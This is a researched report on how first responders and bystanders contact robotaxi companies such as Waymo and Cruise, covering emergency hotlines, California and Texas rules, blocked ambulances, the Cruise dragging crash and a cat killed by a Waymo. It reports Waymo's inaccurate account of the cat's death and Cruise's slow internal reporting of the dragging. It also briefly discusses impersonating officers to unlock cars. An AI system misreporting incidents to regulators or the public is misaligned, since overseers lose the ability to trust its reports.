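Firefighters are more likely to want the car out of the way at once, while passengers who contact support usually want it to stop or take a different route. Emergency crews also have no app or account with the company, and the car may be empty. Companies therefore give them a dedicated hotline.

Crews have needed a phone line to the company for years. Kerr (2023) reported on a San Francisco recording in which a police officer describes a Waymo inching towards a water line that firefighters had just filled. Police put the car in park and waited for Waymo to collect it. The city's fire department had counted 55 similar episodes in six months. Its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a meeting that her crews could not be watching a driverless car "when we've got ladders to throw".

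### Calling Waymo, step by step

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) describes the procedure for the company's Jaguar cars. An officer can recognise the car by its white paint, the sensor dome on its roof and the company name on its side, and then either calls a toll-free number, which Waymo staffs 24 hours a day, or scans the QR code on both front windows, next to the mirrors. The code seems to be a fairly recent addition, since Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024), published three months earlier, has no page about it.

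Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, the car's number and licence plate, and its location if known. An officer beside the car can easily give these details, but a dispatcher would need someone at the scene to read out the plate.

The Event Response Team handles these calls. If a remote assistance agent is already helping the car when an officer walks up, the agent hands over to that team. Its staff can unlock the doors, lower the windows, say whether anyone is inside and confirm that the car will stay where it is. They can also explain how to cut the power or take manual control.

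Officers can also start a call from inside the car by pressing any of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. Waymo's staff then call the car if they haven't already. Only hotline callers have to identify the vehicle, presumably because staff can tell which car an in-vehicle call comes from. But the officer has to open the door or lean through a window to reach the button, which is awkward in traffic, especially if the car might move.

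At a traffic stop, staff can lower the windows so an officer can talk to them from the roadside. Equipment in the cabin still has to pick up the officer's voice over sirens and pump engines. Waymo does not mention an outside microphone in either edition of the guide.

### Stopping the car is easier than moving it

Emergency crews do not need to contact Waymo to keep a stationary car from driving off. The car will not drive itself while a door is open, so Waymo tells crews to open one and leave it open until they have turned the car off or cut its low-voltage power. If the doors are locked and crews need to get in immediately, they should break a window. If there is time, and no sign of smoke, fire or an overheating battery, they can ask Waymo to unlock the doors.

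Even with the door open, an officer who wants to drive the car away must first ask Waymo's staff to authorise manual mode, because the gear selector, parking brake and power button do not respond to a person while the car is in autonomous mode. Staff may ask for proof of identity. The officer then tries to change gear, and if the selector responds, the car is in manual mode.

Waymo prefers a flatbed truck for towing, because dragging the car on its wheels can damage it. In an emergency, such as when crews cannot reach the company, the guide permits clearing the road by "appropriate means" but warns that this will probably damage the sensors. A fire engine could presumably push the car aside, but the crew would have to decide to do so knowing that someone might be inside.

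An officer can direct a human driver by pointing. Waymo wrote in its 2025 guide that its cars are "designed to respond to customary first responders instructions", but the December 2024 California edition does not include that sentence. If the cars reliably followed such instructions, crews would rarely need the hotline.

### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

Police and firefighters in Austin tried pointing, without success, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 on West Sixth Street, in the city's nightlife district. The first 911 call came at 1:58 am. Roger Patterson, the ambulance commander who also gave the city's figures on sleeping passengers, described the response at a council meeting on 29 April, according to The Austin Chronicle.

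About eight minutes after the first call, Patterson said, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer drove the car to a parking garage within about a minute and a half of arriving, according to Route Fifty's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). That figure excludes the time between the car stopping and the officer arriving.

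A video of the Nueces Street car spread widely, but a lesser-known blockage nearby was probably worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh Streets, but four or five Waymos were queuing at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars south. Battalion chief Matt Holmes said they kept trying for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo.

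At Sixth and Guadalupe, help came after people at the scene requested it. The cars may also have sent requests, but neither account mentions any, and any such requests did not clear the road during the minutes of waving.

It is less clear who or what first alerted Waymo on Nueces Street. The car may have sent a help request, fleet monitoring may have flagged it, or the officer may have called. Waymo's procedure required the officer to get authorisation to drive, so the officer probably spoke to someone at the company before the car moved. Either of them could have started that conversation, because staff sometimes call into a car before anyone presses a button.

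City officials said the blockage on Nueces Street did not affect patient care. That statement can't be assumed to cover the second blockage, at Guadalupe, where several ambulances were queued. The Austin Chronicle applies it only to the first blockage, and Route Fifty, which quoted a similar statement from the ambulance service soon after the shooting, did not mention the second.

Austin also expects companies to set up a geofence, a digital boundary that their cars must stay outside, with a radius of about 1,000 feet around a major emergency. City staff said this was not done quickly on 1 March, and Patterson said the zone was "significantly smaller" than expected. A prompt, full-size geofence might have prevented both blockages without anyone having to notice a particular car and call the company.

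Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars obeyed traffic lights more than officers' hand signals. Holmes described a Waymo that drove into a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. Austin had logged 248 incidents of all kinds since 2023, including collisions and near misses, though it does not verify the reports.

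Council member Paige Ellis objected that calling a company is a poor use of police and ambulance time in an emergency. Waymo sent no one to the April meeting. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had answered officials' questions and given them a confidential account of the night, including planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

The hotline also depends on crews knowing about it. Austin had trained its crews, and San Antonio's had received training and quick-reference guidance. Dallas was still working out its procedures in March, although Route Fifty reported that Waymo had started running cars there the week before the shooting. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas group that campaigns for safer transport, took a more favourable view of the night, pointing out that four years earlier police officers had no system for getting into such a car and moving it.

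### California's time limits

California's Assembly Bill 1777 puts time limits on the companies. It became law on 27 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), but the companies' duties towards emergency crews took effect on 1 July 2026. The text is now section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code and is available on FindLaw.

Companies must keep a dedicated phone line open, at no cost to public agencies, whenever one of their driverless vehicles is on a public road. A remote human operator must answer calls within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency response official move it, or make it move as the official directs. These officials include police officers, first responders and emergency dispatchers, among others.

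Each vehicle must have a two-way voice device for emergency officials near the vehicle. Officials can also send an "emergency geofencing message", which orders a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area.

| Duty | Limit | What has to happen within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | 30 seconds | A person picks up the call |
| Voice device at the vehicle | 30 seconds | The official reaches a person |
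| Geofencing message | 2 minutes | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area |
| Setting up geofencing with an official | 30 business days | The company supplies the information needed to send and receive messages |

None of these limits covers how soon a car moves. A company could answer in ten seconds, spend five minutes working out how to get the car past a fire engine, and still meet the phone rule. It meets the two-minute geofencing limit once it sends the direction, even if a car cannot find a way out and is still inside the zone. The limits also start only when an official makes contact, so the minutes that crews in Austin spent waving at the cars would not have counted.

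The law sets no minimum size for a geofence. An official can identify the place by an address, an intersection or coordinates. If the official gives only an intersection, the company may have to guess how far the emergency extends, and the disagreement in Austin over 1,000 feet could happen again.

The wording about the voice device is also open to dispute. Land Line, a trucking magazine, described the bill as requiring "two-way interior and exterior communication systems", but the section does not use the word "exterior". A company might argue that a button on the steering wheel and an open window are enough. However, the device must let officials near the vehicle communicate "effectively", and a firefighter who has to put their head inside a car to be heard could fairly argue that it doesn't.

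California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that it meets most of these duties when it applies for a permit, but its wording differs slightly from the law's. Under the law, whoever answers the phone must have "situational awareness" of all autonomous vehicles on public roads and must be able to stop or move the vehicle. The DMV asks for awareness of "the autonomous vehicle" and for staff with the power to stop or move it, but it doesn't clearly require those staff to answer the phone. A company that read only the DMV's version might think it could answer in time and then transfer the call, which would delay help for the crew. The law seems to rule out such a transfer.

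If a car has controls that let someone inside take over, the company must train "law enforcement and firefighters" and give them access to the controls in an emergency. The phrase doesn't mention ambulance crews. Paramedics who work for a fire department may well count as firefighters, but those who work for a separate ambulance service might have to phone the company or wait for the police, even when the car is blocking their ambulance.

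Trucks and other vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the requirements for a voice device and access to controls, but not from those for a phone line and geofencing. Under the DMV's rules, driverless trucks may run only on specified routes. If conditions force a truck off its route, its remote staff "shall follow direction given by first responders".

The California DMV adopted its rules on 28 April 2026. It warned in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that companies could face permit restrictions or suspension if their vehicles violate a geofence. It can also cut a company's fleet, area or hours without suspending the whole permit. That makes the threat more believable, because a regulator may hesitate to shut down a large taxi service over one blocked street but could plausibly keep it out of a district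 for a month.

Police can now also send a company a notice when one of its vehicles appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. These notices give the DMV a record of bad driving but don't help an officer who needs the car to move.

### Texas and the federal government

A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 2807, requires driverless vehicle companies to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it. The requirement was due to take effect at the end of May 2026. According to Route Fifty, companies must certify that their vehicles can obey traffic law and supply a plan for how emergency responders "should interact with the automated motor vehicle". EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new rules to cases of robotaxis blocking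 emergency crews.

A plan helps crews who have read it, but it does not require anyone to answer the phone within a set time. Route Fifty lists no such limit among the Texas requirements. Austin cannot set one itself because Texas has barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017. For the same reason, the city can ask for its 1,000-foot geofence but probably cannot enforce it.

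The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to developers in a letter dated 8 July, a week after California's limits took effect. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". It had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and told companies to focus on the problem immediately.

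The letter promised meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions but set no deadline for the fixes. Morrison also said NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that leave significant safety problems unsolved. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA added that it had started work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and new guidance for developers.

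California's limits let a crew more quickly reach a person who can help. NHTSA complains that the software should have recognised the fire or the flares, so that the crew did not need to call at all. Better software would help more, since it would save the crew's time as well as the company's, but the company can improve the phone line much sooner, and crews will still need it whenever the software fails.

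### Since July

Complaints continued after California's limits began. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, contacted the state about Waymos that had made the 4 July traffic worse, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Geofencing messages might not have been available for the holiday traffic, because the law defines an emergency as "a sudden, unexpected occurrence" and the date of the holiday is known in advance. A medical emergency in the jam would presumably qualify, but the cars would already be in the way by then.

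A week later, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that a city supervisor wanted to fine companies whose vehicles interfere with emergency work. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards with a similar aim. In September, San Diego's council called for more safeguards, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026). On 10 November, a camera recorded a Waymo trying to get around California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

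The Interstate 280 case suggests that the problem in NHTSA's letter persisted four months later, though a single video cannot show whether it had become rarer. The case is also poor evidence about the 30-second rule, because how quickly a company answers calls does not determine whether its cars try to drive around a police blockade. Judging the rule would require data on how long callers waited, how long it then took to move the car, and how many vehicles were still inside a geofence several minutes after the order.

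### Who may give orders to a car

Staff on Waymo's hotline for first responders need to know who is calling, because they can unlock a car or hand over its controls, and in California they must also act on orders to clear an area. Knowing the number doesn't show that a caller is a first responder, because Waymo prints it in a public guide and puts a code for it on the windows of its cars.

Waymo asks callers for their name and agency, and its staff may then request "identification verification information". Waymo does not describe this check in the guide, which is sensible because an impostor could prepare for it, but an officer may first encounter the check during an emergency.

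If checking a caller took 20 seconds, few people would object to the delay for one car in one lane. Repeating the check for each of five cars, as at Sixth and Guadalupe, would take 100 seconds while ambulances waited. Staff could avoid most of this delay by checking the caller once and then dealing with every car on the street.

California's limits leave companies some room to check who is contacting them. The 30-second limit ends when somebody answers the call, so a company can then ask for identification without breaking the rule. Geofencing requests are tighter, because any check must fit within the two minutes after the company receives the message. The 30 business days allowed for setting up geofencing should help, since a company and a dispatch centre can agree on contacts or codes in that time. A patrol officer who comes across a stuck car may have no such arrangement.

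People who want to give emergency crews more power over driverless cars can point to the power crews already have over human drivers. An officer in uniform can wave a driver through a red light without giving a name or reading out a licence plate. A driver who obstructs an emergency response can be fined or even jailed, as NHTSA pointed out in its letter. To direct a driverless car, the officer has to find a phone number, explain the problem to a stranger and perhaps prove their identity. A code that unlocked manual mode without a call would save time, as would a link that let dispatchers clear an area from their own screens.

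Companies have the most reason to be cautious with callers when the car has a passenger. Someone impersonating an officer could get the doors unlocked on a person travelling alone at night, or have the car held in place while an accomplice approached. Manual mode would let a thief drive the car away. Geofencing messages can be sent by any "commonly available" means of communication, which helps small fire departments but also makes hoaxes easier if the company accepts ordinary email. The DMV requires companies to defend their vehicles against "false vehicle control commands", and a convincing phone call to the right employee could have much the same effect as a hack.

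Real officers can misuse these powers too. Waymo directs police who want a car's data to send a warrant, subpoena or similar legal document. Police may need only a phone call to have a car held with a passenger inside, although this can restrict the passenger's freedom more than handing over a video would. California limits geofencing and the use of a car's own controls to emergencies, but its rule that staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle does not state that limit.

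How strictly the company checks a caller's identity could reasonably depend on how much harm an impostor could do. A request to keep a stopped, empty car where it is needs almost no check, because anyone can already do that by opening a door. Orders to clear an area affect many more people, but they can come from dispatch centres the company has already verified. Requests to unlock an occupied car or hand over its controls should get the strictest check, which can still be quick if staff can see a uniform or a fire engine through the car's cameras. An impostor could wear a fake uniform but would still have to be at the car.

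Confirming that an officer is genuine does not protect against a bad order. An officer at one end of a street may not know that ambulances are coming from the other end, and could send five cars into their path. A dispatcher can see more of the emergency, and the company's staff can see where all of its cars are, so there is good reason to involve both when an order covers a whole area. An officer standing next to a single car should still be able to move it with very little discussion.

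## Bystanders and other drivers trying to raise the alarm

Someone outside a robotaxi has no support button or dedicated hotline. If they see a car blocking the road or about to do something dangerous, they can try speaking to it, contact the company through a public number or website, or call the city. These routes can work when the car stays there for half an hour, but they are much less useful when the danger lasts only seconds.

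### Public ways to reach the company

Speaking to the car rarely helps, because bystanders have no button they can press to talk to Waymo's staff, and the voice devices that California now requires are for emergency officials.

The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reported that the only official option for someone outside a Waymo was to scan a QR code on the car, which opened a web page with contact details. A pedestrian can easily reach the code, but a driver stuck behind the car would have to get out and walk up to it in traffic.

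People can also phone, if they know the number. San José Spotlight's *Is there a phone number residents can call* lists two numbers for asking Waymo to move a car that is blocking a driveway or holding up traffic. One reaches Waymo's general support staff through a phone menu, and the other reaches Google. Waymo may have opened these lines to the public after The New York Times' story, or the lines may already have existed without much publicity. Waymo apparently doesn't print a phone number on its cars. General support staff are unlikely to be the people who advise the ADS, so they would probably have to pass the message on.

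After a collision, witnesses can use a separate phone line and web form, as well as the code on the door. Waymo offers these mainly for exchanging details and handling insurance claims, and tells witnesses to call 911 first if anyone is hurt. It also tells them to look for a signal on the car's roof dome showing that the ADS has registered the event, which helps witnesses who are wondering whether the company already knows.

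Waymo's general contact form doesn't help with a problem that is still happening. Waymo uses it to ask people with feedback on its driving where the car was and "When did this happen?"

Tesla and Zoox publish phone numbers for their riders. A bystander could call those numbers, but the staff who answer probably expect a caller with a trip they can look up.

The remaining option is to call the city. Many American cities use 311 for non-emergency calls. A 311 call may add to a city's count of incidents, but it doesn't help move the car unless someone at the city contacts the company. A 911 dispatcher can call the first responder hotline, where California's 30-second limit applies. Calling 911 may therefore be the public's fastest way to reach a Waymo employee who can deal with the car, but people are rightly reluctant to do that for a traffic jam.

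### Contact markers on delivery robots

Several states require clearer labels on sidewalk delivery robots. Arizona Legislature's *28-1226. Equipment* requires each robot to have a marker with the owner's name and contact information and a unique identification number. Louisiana Legislature's *Personal delivery device equipment* has nearly the same wording. Iowa Legislature's *321O.6 Equipment* requires the marker to name the business that operates the robot. Maryland General Assembly's *2022 Maryland Statutes* (2022) also requires a visible number and company contact details, and it forbids the robots from blocking public rights of way.

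A company with several robots in a neighbourhood may need the unit number to know which one a caller means. But "contact information" could be an email address, and the equipment sections in Arizona and Louisiana do not require anyone to answer.

In Washington State, the marker seems to be mostly for use after an incident. The Association of Washington Cities (2019) told its members that the details were there so police could mail a citation to the responsible party if a robot caused an incident. Companies would report incidents to the police and the state licensing department once a year. This may help a city fine a company, but a wheelchair user who can't get past a stopped robot needs someone to answer the phone.

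The marker rules don't require companies to count incoming calls, so the rules don't show how often people use the markers. A passer-by may well find it quicker to push a small robot aside than to phone about it.

Florida requires more than a label. Under the text from the Florida Senate, a robot may use a sidewalk or crosswalk only while its operator is "actively controlling or monitoring" its navigation. If operators follow that rule, they should notice a stuck robot without a call from the public. Waymo's event-driven assistance has no equivalent to this monitoring.

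### Fifty minutes behind two Waymos

In May 2026, a driver who posts on TikTok as Emily filmed herself at a traffic light with two Waymos that would not move. According to Wilson (2026), in *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*, she said she had been there for 50 minutes and about ten green lights, and had just called 911. The dispatcher told her someone had already reported it and an officer was on the way.

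One of the Waymos then began to reverse. Emily feared it would hit someone, but it opened a gap, and a woman from the car behind got out and guided Emily between the two Waymos.

Emily's video is the only evidence for most of this, and neither she nor Waymo had replied to questions when the story appeared. Her numbers also don't fit together well, because ten traffic light cycles in 50 minutes would make each cycle five minutes long, and most take a minute or two. She may have missed some cycles or overestimated the time, but even 20 minutes is a long time for a car to block a lane.

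Waymo could have learned of the problem well before she called 911, first from the cars themselves. A vehicle that stays put through a green light is much easier to detect than one circling a parking lot, so the ADS should have asked for help, or fleet monitoring should have flagged the stop, within a light or two. Waymo may have known almost from the start but been unable to get the cars moving. An agent's suggestion might even have caused the reversing.

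Emily could have phoned Waymo after two or three green lights, but she captioned her video "Who can I yell at because what?", which suggests she didn't know whom to call. She could not have scanned a code on the front doors from her seat. The drivers queuing behind her were in the same position. At least one person, perhaps one of those drivers, called 911 before she did, but Wilson does not report when.

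The dispatcher who took that earlier call could have rung Waymo's hotline immediately, and may have done so, but Emily heard only that an officer was coming. If the dispatcher left it to the officer to contact Waymo, the company would not have got the message until a police car reached the scene, possibly through the queue that the Waymos had caused.

Emily's call became a request for help with the Waymos only if the dispatcher or the officer passed it on. She got out because a car happened to move and a stranger stood in the road and directed her, not because of the call. The Waymos may have stayed where they were after she left.

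Complaints like hers may be common. A commenter on the video described reporting a stationary Waymo to a dispatcher who "just sighed heavily" on hearing the company's name. This is only an anecdote, but a dispatcher who often hears this complaint should at least know which number to call.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

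Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of the crash with the California commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise's people knew and what they told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both investigations.

| Time after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
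| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |
| 2 minutes | A bystander's call alerts 911 |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews are at the scene and ask remote staff, through the car, to keep it still |
| 10 to 15 minutes | Cruise's own field staff arrive |
| About 6 hours | An engineer tells colleagues that the car moved with her underneath |

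The automated driving system (ADS) detected a collision but did not detect that a person was under the car. It had started tracking the woman 38 seconds before the impact, but tracked her only intermittently in the last two seconds. Just before the car hit her, the lidar, the laser sensors that helped the collision software locate objects, detected only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

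Because of that error, the car responded as it would to a side impact and pulled over, instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the ADS did not treat its position as an acceptable place to stop.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The ADS briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. It ended the manoeuvre because one wheel was turning differently from the others. Without that difference, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

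Fortune (2024) concluded that Quinn Emanuel's investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw. In notes from Cruise's internal interviews, one operator recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and said "You could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either of them because one declined an interview and the other did not respond.

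Koopman writes that the team "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". This slightly overstates the evidence, because an operator could have heard the bumps and watched the car pull over without realising that the woman was still underneath. But at least one operator apparently knew the car had hit a pedestrian, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called 911.

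People on the street knew that a woman was trapped under a Cruise car because they could see her. Lee Goins, who drives a bus for disabled passengers, told Parker and Behle (2023), in *Witness describes saving woman trapped under Cruise car*, that he noticed a pair of tennis shoes in the road and then a body under the car. He lay down to speak to her and found that she was alive. Three people were standing on the sidewalk and a man was by a car. Goins shouted to ask whether anyone had called the police. The man said no, and Goins dialled 911.

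Goins remembered a green Honda, but investigators identified a Nissan, so some of his details may be wrong. His account of the call is still plausible, and a video that Cruise later showed to regulators includes bystanders looking under the Cruise car and using their phones. Another caller may have reached dispatchers before he did.

Koopman says that Cruise "got lucky" that a bystander called. Somebody would probably have called eventually, since this was a downtown street at 9:30 in the evening. On an empty road, the injured woman might have had to wait for Cruise's field staff to find her.

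No bystander could have prevented the dragging, which began a twentieth of a second after the car stopped and lasted seven seconds. The remote staff had little more chance, because they connected with perhaps four seconds left and their video was slightly delayed.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance before moving again after a collision. This would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor bumps, and Cruise was already facing heavy criticism for blocking streets. Still, a short wait seems worth the disruption when the software can't tell whether somebody is under the car. Exponent itself accepted that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

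Information from the scene also moved slowly inside Cruise. A contractor at the scene saw and photographed blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Someone told him to bring his phone to a Cruise building instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, understood that night that the car had dragged her. The engineer who told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 am had worked it out from the car's data.

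### Twenty-five seconds to save a cat

On 27 October 2025, a bystander in San Francisco had a little time to raise the alarm but no reliable way to do so. A Waymo had stopped for passengers outside Randa's Market when the shop's cat, KitKat, walked under it. The bystander, Meg Brigman, crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out, but he moved towards the back. Within seconds of her stepping away, the car drove off and ran over him. He died soon afterwards.

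Security video showed that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, according to Mission Local (2025). Waymo had said that he "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". The company later said it had not mentioned Brigman because it did not want to suggest that she was to blame, but this does not explain why it said the cat had darted under a moving car.

Brigman told The New York Times that she had not known whether to hit one of the cameras or scream. Twenty-five seconds was barely enough time to scan the code, open the page and find a number, let alone explain the problem. Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and said that the car left once she was out of its path. She had probably been helping to hold it in place by crouching in front of it, but she had no way of knowing that it would leave when she stepped back.

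Brigman later wondered whether she should have stood in front of the car, but her partner thought that would have been far too risky. Opening a door, as Waymo advises emergency crews to do, might have been safer, but she may not have known to do that, and the doors may have been locked.

Defenders of Waymo point out that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in the city every year, and that a human could easily have missed the cat too. Brigman replies that a driver would have seen her kneeling in front of the car and asked if everything was all right. Most drivers probably would have, though some would have wanted to get away from a stranger crouching by their car at midnight.

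Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies vehicle technology, told The New York Times that Waymos can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but that working out why someone is looking under the car "sounds like a hard problem". Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, gave Mission Local a simpler explanation, that autonomous vehicles have no memory of what goes out of sight. That is too sweeping, since the Cruise car had tracked a pedestrian for more than half a minute. But both cars drove off with something underneath that their sensors could see shortly before, and in a future case it could be a child.

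### Why onlookers do not report

Brigman tried to help at once but had no way to stop the car. The drivers stuck behind the two Waymos had phones and plenty of time but still delayed. This may be partly due to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present.

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of personal problems. Each student sat alone in a room and talked to the others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one speaker had what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. The experimenters measured how long the student took to leave the room and find help, and stopped after six minutes.

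| Other people the student believed were listening | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who believed four others were listening did. No one who had failed to report it within three minutes did so later. Each of these two groups had only 13 students.

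Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so the students were not indifferent. Darley and Latané suggested that when others could also act, each person feels less responsible, expects less of the blame, and can assume that somebody else is already helping.

The victim's chance of getting help doesn't necessarily fall when each person in a larger group is less likely to help. If each of *n* onlookers has a probability *P* of helping by a certain time, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the percentages in the table, this gives 85% for one onlooker, 86% for two and 84% for five. The main drawback of a larger group was delay. By 45 seconds, the chance that the victim had received help was about 50% with one onlooker and zero with five.

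Later researchers looked more closely at how one person's chance of helping differs from the chance that anyone helps. Philpot (2020) points out that the bystander effect does not establish how often at least one person steps in. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of security footage from Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, which found that somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents of public violence.

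The bystander effect also depends on how dangerous the emergency is. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) reviewed research on both dangerous and non-dangerous emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that a meta-analysis found the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse, making people more likely to intervene when others are there.

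The bystander effect may still apply to calling for help. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that the presence of others reduced people's willingness to run and call for help. People were also less willing to act when they thought someone more competent was present.

Drivers behind a stopped Waymo are in some ways like the students in their separate rooms. They can't tell who has already phoned, so each can assume that somebody has, as somebody had in Emily's case. They may also assume that Waymo is watching its own car and is best able to deal with the problem.

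But an empty car has no visible victim, so people feel less pressure to act. The findings about dangerous emergencies are not very reassuring either, because a stopped car looks like a nuisance even when it is blocking an ambulance further back. A driver who can't get home, though, has a selfish reason to call that the students did not have. The percentages from 1968 are therefore a poor guide to how many drivers would report a stuck robotaxi.

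The Cruise crash was much closer to the emergencies in the research. According to Goins, the man he asked said nobody had called the police. That fits the bystander effect, but the people there had perhaps two minutes to act and may have been in shock. By asking, Goins learned whether anyone else had acted, which the students could not do, and he called at once.

Darley and Latané's students also found it easier than Emily to find someone to tell, because an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor when they left their rooms. A driver behind a Waymo has to work out whom to tell. The formula for group help assumes that each extra person brings a separate chance of success, but if nobody in the queue knows how to contact Waymo, ten drivers are no more likely to reach it directly than one.

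## When the car's requests and the public's calls fail together

Even a driver who knows exactly whom to call needs someone at the company to answer. Calls from the public are most useful as a backup when the car's own requests go wrong, so they add protection only to the extent that they still work at those times.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 of the cars' requests for help goes unanswered, and so does one in 20 phone calls about a stuck car. If the two failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of the other, both routes fail in 1/100 × 1/20 of cases, or one in 2,000. But if half of the phone calls go unanswered when the car's request does, both routes fail in one case in 200. That is ten times as often, even though each route's overall failure rate is the same.

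Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event disables several protections at once. A building with two water pumps on the same electricity supply has a spare if one pump breaks, but not if the power goes out. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco overloaded both Waymo's remote assistance and its hotline for first responders.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at around 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

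Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. In the early days of its service, the company had introduced confirmation checks as a precaution, in which a car waits for a remote agent's approval to go. The checks had worked in smaller outages, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level. Agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at junctions until they did.

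The cars had therefore recognised that they needed help and asked for it, but the response to their requests failed. The 7,000 crossings show that the software could often cope, but they don't give a success rate, because Waymo has not said how many involved a request or how long those cars waited.

Between 4:30 pm and just after 10 pm, callers to the city's 311 line filed 20 reports about Waymos impeding traffic, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*. One caller had spent almost 15 minutes trying to cross one junction because a Waymo was blocking the bus.

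The city later made a fuller count. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the California Public Utilities Commission for itself and the city's emergency services, lists 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight. The city had recorded six on the previous Saturday. It learned of 32 of the 42 through calls to 311, seven through calls to 911, and others from fire chiefs and bus and tram operators, with some incidents reported in more than one way. The city thinks it missed many more because its staff were too busy to write everything down.

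The times in the table come from the city, Waymo's January filing to the commission, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on the mayor's text messages.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo to make room for other crews |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; around this time, 911 dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
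| About 5 pm | The cars' confirmation requests rise well above normal |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo that is blocking the way to a fire in Chinatown |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the same fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
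| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more incident reports than at any other time that day |
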